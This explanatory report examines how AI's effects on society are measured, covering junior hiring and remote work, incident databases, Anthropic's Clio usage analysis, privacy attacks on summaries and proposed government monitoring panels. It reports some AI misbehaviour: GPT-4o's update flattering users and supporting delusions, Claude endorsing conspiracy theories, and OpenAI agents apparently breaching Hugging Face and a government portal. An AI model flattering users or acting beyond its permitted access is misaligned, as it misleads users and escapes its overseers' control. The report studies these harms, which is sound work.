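Working from home spread through many of the same occupations as AI. Software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers studying AI have therefore mistaken an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. When junior staff work remotely, they learn more slowly and are harder to supervise, so firms have less reason to hire them. The economists examined records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

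When two possible causes overlap, an analysis that includes only one of them also picks up part of the other's effect. Let a be the true effect of exposure to AI and b the true effect of exposure to remote work, both on the same scale, with a correlation of ρ between the two exposures. An analysis of AI alone will find an effect of

a + ρb

Lambert and Schindler report a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work. If AI had no effect and remote work cut the junior share of new hires by 5 percentage points, an analysis of AI alone would still show a cut of about 0.77 × 5, or 3.9 points. In their data, each exposure alone predicted a fall of 4–5 points in the junior share by 2025. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

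The timing also favours remote work as the explanation. Harvard economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) that the junior share of hires in all four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared. LLMs cannot have caused that part of the decline. According to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, the fall had reached 8–11% by 2025. If those are percentage points, roughly half of the fall came before ChatGPT.

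The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found firms were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely.

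Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on the payroll data and found much less support for it. Adjusting for remote work reduced the difference only from 18 points to 15. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When the team followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of hires going to young workers.

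The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the data. Lambert and Schindler identify junior hires by their position and work history, while the payroll study uses age. Online CVs probably also under-represent clerical workers, whose jobs are exposed to AI but often hard to do from home.

A third source is the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used it to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They thought this might be the first summer when AI use at work was widespread enough to affect new graduates. The graduates' unemployment rate from June to August was 7.3%, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range, according to Reporter.gr's *Is artificial intelligence "killing" jobs for university graduates?*, an article in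 Greek. The rate had not risen significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change that conclusion.

These results conflict less with the payroll study than they appear to. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed in the survey but doesn't appear among the exposed occupations in the payroll data. The survey is also small, so it could miss a moderate increase in unemployment.

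Young people without degrees are also an imperfect comparison group, because AI may be hurting some of them too, such as office clerks and receptionists. The payroll study found a similar gap in exposed occupations that employ few graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* relies on much the same comparison when it argues that AI is probably not responsible for the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees.

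### What would separate the explanations

Two related gases helped scientists tell whether CFC-11 was coming from new production or leaking from foam. Economists need a similar clue, an effect that AI would cause and remote work would not.

In the payroll study, young workers' employment fell most in occupations where, according to usage records from the AI developer Anthropic, people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly used AI to assist their own work. Remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But tasks that are easy to give to AI may also be easy to send to a contractor abroad, so the pattern is only suggestive evidence that AI caused the decline.

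The gap's growth from 15% to 19% in less than a year is also easier to explain by AI, which kept improving, than by a move to remote work that happened mostly in 2020 and 2021. But firms could still be adjusting to remote work, or remote work may have started the decline in junior hiring and AI prolonged it.

A better test would use jobs where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ. Bank tellers are exposed to AI but work on site, while therapists and lawyers can work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure. If AI is the main cause, firms should be hiring fewer young tellers but about as many young therapists, and the reverse if remote work is. Such jobs are uncommon, however. Because the two exposures have a correlation of 0.77, estimates of their separate effects are about 1.6 times as uncertain as they would be if the exposures were unrelated (1 / √(1 − 0.77²)).

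Data on what firms actually did would be better still. Lambert and Schindler found that firms and regions that advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 later hired relatively fewer junior workers. It would be more persuasive to find that firms that ended remote work resumed hiring juniors while continuing to use AI, since remote work would then be the likely cause of the reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson's team cannot make such comparisons with its current data because ADP does not identify the firms. Even if it did, the results would need careful interpretation, because firms that adopted remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later.

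The payroll records are good evidence that large firms are hiring fewer young people for AI-exposed office jobs. AI probably explains some of the decline since 2022, but nobody can say how much until someone makes these comparisons.

### Incidents that someone has to report

Unlike background monitoring networks, incident collections start with a harm that someone has already noticed. The AI Incident Database, a public website launched in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, usually news articles. Its editors decide which to include and group reports of the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage. The monitor also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

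These collections can provide details that statistical records lack. An entry may name the AI system, the person it harmed and the sequence of events, whereas Kobak's method cannot determine whether an LLM edited a particular abstract. Similarly, local officials could provide details about illegal CFC-11 that atmospheric scientists' measurements lacked.

The number of incidents in a collection is a poor guide to how often AI causes harm. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, up 56% from about 149 in 2023. If 1,000 incidents had happened each year, an increase in the share reported from 15% to 23% would have produced almost the same rise. Such an increase is quite possible, because journalists write more about AI when the public is interested in it. Nobody knows the true number of incidents, or how many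 times people used AI without harm.

News coverage is also uneven. A strange failure by a famous chatbot in an English-speaking country is much more likely to make the news than a wrongly refused benefit claim in a country with few reporters. The OECD's software can process far more articles than human editors, but it misses harms that no article describes.

The effects in the PubMed and payroll records would be especially hard to report. An author who uses an LLM to polish an abstract has nothing to complain about, even if millions of similar edits make scientific writing more uniform. Someone a firm didn't hire usually can't tell whether AI was the reason. If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, it may harm thousands of people without any of them having a specific incident to report.

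Even a break-in with an obvious victim can take time to trace. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a breach on 16 July 2026. OpenAI did not identify its own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as the likely cause until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, OpenAI learned of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal.

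## What AI developers' usage records show

The companies that run AI systems have logs of what people typed and how the system replied. These usage records are much fuller than any incident collection. But no staff could read millions of conversations a day, and people tell chatbots things about their health, work and families that they would not want a stranger to read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio to avoid both problems. Claude reads the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

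### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which Claude first answers a set of questions about each conversation in a sample, such as "what task is the user asking for?" Each answer is called a facet. A program can compute simpler facets, such as the number of messages, without Claude.

A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into k clusters in a way that keeps this sum small:

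Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and μ(i) is the average embedding of its cluster. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

Claude then reads a sample from each cluster and gives the cluster a title and a short summary. Finally, Clio groups thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings, which analysts can explore on a map.

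Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. Claude is instructed to leave out private details when it answers the questions and when it summarises a cluster. Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

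In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because they move between subjects and weren't written to fit a category. The test also measured how well Clio sorts common topics, which is a different task from detecting a rare harm. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

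### Abuse that no single conversation revealed

Clio's most useful unexpected finds were patterns across accounts. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam network, and banned it. Another cluster revealed accounts using one elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play, and a third led to people reselling access to Claude.

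Anthropic's staff also compared Clio's results with those of the automated filters that flag harmful conversations. The filters had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as dangerous, and had often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. But the staff treated Claude's ratings as the correct answers, so they could not have found mistakes that both the filters and Claude made.

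Clio is closer to non-target screening than to the monitoring of listed gases, because it can reveal patterns that nobody named in advance. But the questions analysts choose still limit what it can reveal. If they ask only what task the user wanted, a conversation in which Claude gently encourages a delusion may be grouped with creative writing. The analysis would then miss the encouragement, much as a Medusa misses some gases that pass through its cold trap.

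Rare patterns also disappear. If a run covers 250,000 conversations and each cluster must contain at least 50, a pattern found in fewer than one in 5,000 conversations cannot form its own cluster. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the size limits and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The examples of abuse came from runs without these protections, so outsiders who receive only the protected version would probably miss some of them.

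Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. It now samples conversations continuously and can link them to survey answers, and Anthropic has used it to run studies for outside researchers.

### What people use Claude for

Anthropic (2026) published the latest edition of the Economic Index, its recurring study of Claude use, in June. Earlier editions each used a sample from a single week. The fifth covered one million conversations from February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The June edition samples every day, so it can show short-lived changes that a one-week sample could miss. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

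Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. Conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). People delegated more when they used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming and other long tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the ordinary chat products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

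Anthropic also surveyed users and matched the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their conversations. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs. People who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. They also reported learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic notes that people's skills can decline while they feel they are learning.

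The survey is weak evidence about workers in general. About 30% of respondents had computing jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Someone who had already lost a job to AI and stopped paying attention to Claude would be unlikely to answer.

In 2025, OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Who's in Charge?* as evidence that people rely on AI for help with decisions at work. They studied whether such reliance might sometimes do harm.

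### Searching for a harm chosen in advance

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude might be weakening people's judgement. They defined three kinds of risk beforehand. A conversation could give the user false beliefs about reality, lead them to hand moral judgements over to Claude, or lead them to let Claude make or carry out decisions that depend on personal values. Claude rated the severity of each risk, and the team then clustered descriptions of the worrying cases.

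This is listed-substance monitoring followed by open clustering, so the team could find unexpected forms of harm within its three categories but not kinds of harm outside them. It found, for example, that Claude had written romantic messages for people who appeared to send them word for word and return immediately for the next one, sometimes through more than 100 exchanges. Other users addressed Claude as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

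A severe risk of false beliefs was the most common of the severe risks, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that frequency, small errors by the model that does the rating matter a great deal. If p is the true share of harmful conversations, s the share of those that the model catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, it will report

sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose that one conversation in 2,000 is harmful and the model catches 90% of these, but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 2,000. The measured rate will be 0.095% instead of 0.05%, and more than half of the flags will be wrong. As with emissions calculated from an uncertain lifetime, the trend is more reliable than the level if the false-positive rate stays constant. But the false-positive rate may change when people start having different kinds of conversation.

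Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the people who submit ratings may also have changed, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

They also found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that judged its model by users' approval could therefore mistake this kind of harm for an improvement. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025.

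### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

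OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures, such as accuracy and safety, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main measure counts, the frank answer ranks higher. If the two count equally, the flattering answer ranks higher, with an average of 0.75 against 0.65.

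Most of the checks before release looked good. The model did well on standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained the model to win users' approval, which made the second result much less reassuring. The check was circular, like comparing AGAGE's results with an inventory already adjusted to match them.

The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and its published principles discouraged it, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the model.

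Users noticed the change quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) attributed the withdrawal to widespread reports that ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable and was even supporting delusions. OpenAI says it was monitoring early use and feedback, and that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many of them may have received advice from the flattering version.

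Detection took days, compared with five years for CFC-11, because the change was abrupt. Everyone received the new version within two days, and regular users could compare its replies with those of the week before. A similar change spread over a year would have given them no obvious earlier version to compare. The complaints came from people who recognised the flattery, since anyone who believed it had no reason to complain.

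OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It admitted that it had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, though its logs presumably already contained those requests.

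### What the conversations leave out

A log records what someone typed but seldom what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They did find people who returned to say that they had acted on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed, or that they regretted sending a message it had written. But people who return may differ from those who don't. If someone loses a friend because of bad advice and stops using Claude, the log will contain no record of the harm.

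Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to detect. For privacy reasons, Sharma's team could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether a person deferred to Claude a little more each month. Usage records also don't show how important a task is just because people do it often. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), Anthropic found in a November 2026 study that research sessions centred on data analysis, while the scientists it surveyed considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

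Using a developer's own model as the judge creates a conflict of interest, but the errors do not always favour the company. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude for a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. The instructions for describing clusters also slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. Researchers can reduce the first error by allowing "nothing notable" as an answer. Faults that the judge shares with the model it is judging are harder to correct. If a model has learned to flatter, another copy of it may not recognise flattery as a fault.

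Each company also sees only its own users. Anthropic's logs don't cover ChatGPT, and when people run a freely available model on their own computers, no developer receives a log. Someone whose requests Claude keeps refusing can switch to such a model, and misuse would then appear to fall in Anthropic's records even if the total hadn't changed. Published studies usually cover only part of a company's traffic. The original Clio results excluded business customers, who may be using AI for the decisions that affect the most people.

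An AI developer decides which questions to ask of its usage records and which answers to publish. AGAGE could expose false reports of HFC-23 destruction because the gas reached stations that the factories did not control. No equivalent exists for private conversations, so outsiders can check a company's account only if the company gives them access or they obtain conversations another way.

### Public conversations and outside researchers

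WildChat is a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Researchers can read the conversations, so they can investigate any question they like and check a model's judgement against the text. But its users are unrepresentative. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests for image-generator prompts, while another public collection, LMSYS-1M-Chat, had more conversations where people tested the model's limits.

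In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its records, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. According to Anthropic, a Stanford University team found that more than half of the conversations in its sample involved consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, though, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. A University of Oxford team studied users' feelings, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers.

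The groups were free to publish unflattering results. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential business information and details that might help people break its rules. It withheld or edited clusters covering 3–4% of the conversations in each study, mainly clusters that described how users had evaded its safeguards.

The arrangement still left Anthropic with a good deal of control. It chose groups it already knew, paid for the runs and never showed them a raw conversation. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's less casual traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had distorted the results. The Oxford team could not check this because it could not read the conversations.

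Anthropic has invited other researchers to express interest but has not decided how far to expand the programme, which it found slow and expensive to run. Separately, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October 2026 it gave six METR staff access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors, and they may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only a few things, including customer data. The arrangement is meant for judging the company's models and safety practices, so it may not help researchers study how AI affects its users.

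### The privacy objection

Even summaries can reveal information about individuals. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of Clio on their own computers with artificial medical conversations. Their hypothetical attacker knew only the target's age, sex and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. In up to 65% of cases, the attacker could work out the target's illness from the published summaries, and these answers were almost always right. The privacy check at the end of the process failed to catch major leaks.

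Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. Both the planted conversations and the target's would have to be selected by random sampling, which might pick only one conversation in 400, and pass human review. Anthropic also hired a group at Imperial College London to attack the summaries from its 2026 pilot. In two weeks the group failed to identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

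Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out the attacker they were worried about. An outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance, and people already send AI systems very many automated messages. As more researchers gain access, keeping dates secret will protect users less. The two sides disagree mainly about how capable an attacker to plan for. Anthropic's reply is reasonable for a study with three trusted partners but would be weaker for a permanent programme with hundreds.

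The critics want a formal guarantee, of which the best known is differential privacy. It requires that for any possible result S,

P(S with your conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(S without it)

If ε is 0.1, including your conversation can make any published result at most about 11% more likely, whatever the attacker already knows. For a simple count, analysts can achieve this by adding random noise, typically of about 1/ε, or 10 conversations. Noise of that size hardly affects the count for a cluster of 5,000 but would obscure a cluster of eight, so stronger privacy makes rare harms harder to find. Tamkin and colleagues decided against such guarantees because they are hard to apply to written summaries. Annamalai and colleagues point to Urania, a newer system that provides them.

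Some users may object to the analysis itself, however safe the published results are. People with power over users can also use similar methods. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* describes an Anthropic product that gives employers reports based on a sample of their staff's conversations. The product hides names by default, but employers can reveal them. Conversations about health, politics, union activity or harassment complaints count only towards overall totals. If employees doubt those protections, they may take their most sensitive questions to a private account or another company's chatbot. The records would then be least complete on the subjects where bad advice could do the most harm.

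## Designing broad monitoring of AI's effects

To find out what happens to people after they use AI, someone has to measure things outside their conversations with it, such as hiring, exam results and illness. Researchers have long proposed that governments do this. Several governments have now started, but they are looking almost entirely at jobs and the economy.

### Proposals and programmes so far

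*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments should track AI routinely, as they track inflation. It distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes over time. Gender Shades, for example, was a 2018 measurement project that found commercial computer-vision systems performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. In 2019, a US government laboratory tested more than 100 facial recognition systems. Both tests showed performance at a single point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results to be produced continuously.

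Most of their proposals concerned AI systems themselves, including research trends, computing power and the performance of products on the market. They did not ask for special access to companies' internal information. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund measurement that served their own commercial interests. Something like this has happened. The fullest public accounts of how people use AI come from its developers, including Anthropic, where Clark already worked.

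In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued that governments should obtain more data from companies. The firm whose computers run a model can count its use by industry and region, and the developer of an application knows what people use it for. The effects mostly show up elsewhere, in employment figures, surveys and incident reports. They wanted governments to link the usage data with these records, for instance by comparing regional AI use with regional economic results. They also cautioned that a firm that has to report misuse has a reason to detect less of it, and that if reporting is voluntary, the data come from the most willing firms.

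The most developed programme is probably the UK's AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the science and technology department set up in June 2026. Its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), describes plans to collect regular indicators, link public and private data, and give departments dashboards of AI adoption and its economic effects. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) reports that more than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on their use of AI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share insights about AI use in the UK. The institute will publish only "selected analysis" and does not set policy.

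Other countries have parts of such a system. Statistics Canada's *TechStat* programme, which began at the end of 2025, adds questions about AI at work to the national Labour Force Survey and will publish new results once or twice a year. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* reported in April 2026 that the US government planned a public website combining official statistics with data that companies had never shared. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* describes a bill for a similar database, which companies could refuse to join without being treated less favourably by officials.

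*Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) lists national monitors in Germany and France. The OECD's *AI Work labs* (2026) describes an international network of observatories that the OECD and the UN's labour agency launched in 2025. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Goodger and Wierzbicka call for an EU version of the UK institute and for rules requiring AI companies to give researchers usage data. They also describe a workshop where participants chose four indicators to watch: junior vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and workers' share of GDP.

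Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, found no nationally representative survey that links people's use of AI to their health. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI's effects on society as "diffuse and difficult to study", and names education, equality and political radicalisation among the difficult areas.

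Incident collections don't fill this gap, though researchers have suggested better ways to use them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes comparing the trend in harm with the trend in exposure. If incidents double while use triples, incidents per use have fallen by a third. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts epidemiologists' methods for distinguishing an outbreak from a disease's normal level, with corrections for late reports. Both approaches still need someone to notice an incident and report it.

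### A fixed panel of measurements

Nobody seems to have published a design that applies the halocarbon networks' methods to AI. The design below is an inference from what worked and what failed in those networks, and borrows from the published proposals where they fit.

Broad monitoring of AI's effects would start with a fixed panel of about 1,000 time series, such as 50 measures in each of 20 places, which operators would record every month for decades.

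| Area | Possible series | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hiring of under-25s and junior vacancies, by occupation | Payroll records, job advertisements |
| Education | Results of an unchanging test that pupils take without devices | Exam boards |
| Health | First diagnoses of depression, emergency visits | Hospital and clinic records |
| Public text | Word frequencies, share of cited papers that don't exist | PubMed and similar archives |
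| Network traffic | Daily traffic to AI services, by region | Internet providers, web-traffic firms |
| Repeated surveys | What people use AI for and how much they rely on it | National surveys such as Canada's |

The traffic and survey series would mainly measure exposure to AI, and the others would measure its possible effects. As with CFC-11 monitoring, the operators would have to choose what to measure but would not need to predict which series would change, or why.

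The network's designers would define each measure before collecting any data. If a definition had to change, they would run the old and new versions side by side for a year, as AGAGE does when it replaces an instrument. The survey question "Do you use AI?" will become less informative as companies build AI into search engines and word processors, so questions about specific tasks should stay useful for longer.

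Some of the 20 places should have low AI use, as the equivalent of clean-air stations. They could be rural districts, occupations that involve little writing, or schools that keep AI out of lessons. These places also differ from others in ways besides AI use. Parikh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,163 US adults in which 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Operators should therefore match places by education, income and industry before comparing them.

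The panel also needs stored samples, for the same reason Cape Grim's founders stored air. Operators could keep public web pages, job advertisements and pupils' essays (with consent), so that researchers could later look for something nobody had thought to count. They should also ask the main AI systems the same few thousand questions every month and keep the answers. Parikh and colleagues note that companies update their models between observations. Without such an archive, nobody could establish years later what kind of advice people had been getting. Essays and survey answers raise the same privacy problems as chat logs, so access would need limits.

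Finally, two organisations should run separate panels with different data and different funders, as NOAA and AGAGE do. A national statistics office and a group of universities might work. An institute inside a finance ministry would be a poor choice as the only operator, because the ministry may not want to publish a result that embarrasses the government. AI developers should not run either panel, though both panels would need their data.

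### Three lines of evidence

In the CFC-11 case, the gas's concentration declined more slowly than before, the difference in concentration between the hemispheres widened, and spikes appeared in the same samples as other pollution from Asia. Each of these signs has a rough counterpart for AI.

The first is a departure from a trend that began before the AI system or use in question. It is the easiest to find but the weakest on its own, because a recession or a new school curriculum can also change a trend.

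A gap between places with high and low AI use is better evidence. Suppose an index of junior hiring falls from 100 to 88 in a city where 60% of workers use AI, and from 100 to 96 in a similar city where 20% do. The difference between the two falls is

(100 − 88) − (100 − 96) = 8 points

If AI's effect is proportional to its use, the 40-point gap in use between the two cities produces the 8-point difference between their falls. AI then accounts for the whole fall in both cities, 12 points in the first and 4 in the second. But the figures would be the same if a recession caused a 4-point fall in each city and AI had no effect until more than a fifth of workers used it. Parikh and colleagues warn that moderate use may even do good while heavy use does harm.

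The third line of evidence, changes that coincide with known AI events, can help separate these possibilities. If hiring, coding or homework changes on the dates of launches, outages and bans, and changes most where people use AI most, other explanations such as a recession become much less likely, because their effects would not follow those dates.

### The Italian ChatGPT ban

Italy provided such an event when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Less than three weeks into the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) had compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France for *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

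Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% released a new version of some software on a normal day. On the first two working days of the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, a drop of about half, and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose in Italy, and the economists suspected that setting these up had taken time away from work.

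Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reached a different conclusion. The new study covered over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the four after it, to avoid Easter. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to record any output over the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code to fix. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

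The three analyses used different samples and measured output differently, which is a good reason to fix definitions before an event. The first paper tested four measures in two groups of programmers for those two days, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Kreitmeir and Raschky named software releases as their preferred measure, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but readers cannot tell whether they chose it before seeing the results.

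Programmers who got around the ban also made its effect look smaller. If a share c of them did so, then

true effect = measured effect / (1 − c)

If c is one third, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 13% among those who lost access. The ban also left GitHub's own AI coding assistant available, so the studies estimate the effect of losing one tool for a few days. They cannot show how years of using AI affect a programmer's skills.

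Staggered launches give researchers more time. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the eleven weeks in late 2023 when people in the United States, Britain and Canada could draft petitions on Change.org with an AI tool but Australians could not. It found that the tool changed how people wrote petitions but not how well the petitions did.

Outages are shorter but more frequent. *Characterizing and Improving the Reliability of Broadband Internet Access* (2017) used spontaneous home internet failures to study how people respond to unreliable service. Researchers do not seem to have used AI outages this way yet, although Stein and colleagues included minutes of downtime among the figures that governments could request. Suppose an outage cuts a region's coding output by 2% that day, while output normally varies by 5% from day to day. The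 effect of one outage would be too small to distinguish from normal variation, but averaging over 56 outages would bring it to three standard deviations, since (3 × 5 / 2)² ≈ 56. The result would be misleading if systems tend to fail when demand is unusually high, because output on those days would have been unusual anyway.

### How many false alarms to expect

A panel of 1,000 series will raise alarms even if AI has no effect at all. If readings follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance that one falls more than three standard deviations from its expected value is 0.0027. Checking every series monthly therefore gives

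1,000 × 0.0027 = 2.7 false alarms a month

or about 32 a year. Now give each series a partner that measures the same thing independently, such as job advertisements alongside payroll records. If an alarm requires both to be out of range in the same month, the rate becomes

1,000 × 0.0027² × 12 ≈ 0.09 false alarms a year

or one every 11 years. Operators have to choose the partners in advance for this to work. If an analyst with one alarm may look anywhere in the panel for a second, the chance of finding at least one among the other 999 series is 93%.

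Strikes, epidemics and clerical errors produce extreme values in real series more often than a normal distribution predicts. Under Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common alternative with heavier tails, operators would expect about 13 single alarms a month and two paired alarms a year. If they assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, they can be sure only that no more than one reading in nine will cross the alarm threshold, or up to 111 alarms a month.

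Real series are not independent either, and this affects the paired test more. Payroll records and job advertisements describe the same labour market, so a recession moves both. If the second series is out of range in 20% of the months when the first is, the panel will raise 6.5 false paired alarms a year instead of 0.09. A recession would also affect most of the 20 places at once, and the alarms could continue every month until it ended.

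The baseline adds a further error. If operators fit a straight line to n months of past data and extend it to month x, the standard error of the forecast is

σ √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where σ is the scatter around the line, the xᵢ are the months in the baseline, and x̄ is their average. For a forecast two years past the end of a two-year baseline, this is 1.46σ. An operator who kept the threshold at 3σ would get about 40 false alarms a month, even from perfectly normal data.

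Operators can estimate an alarm rule's false-alarm rate by running it on data from before 2022 and counting the alarms. Kobak's team did something similar when it repeated its word counts for earlier years. Operators should also keep and map every reading the rule flags, since a cluster of flagged readings was the first sign of the ozone hole in NASA's satellite data.

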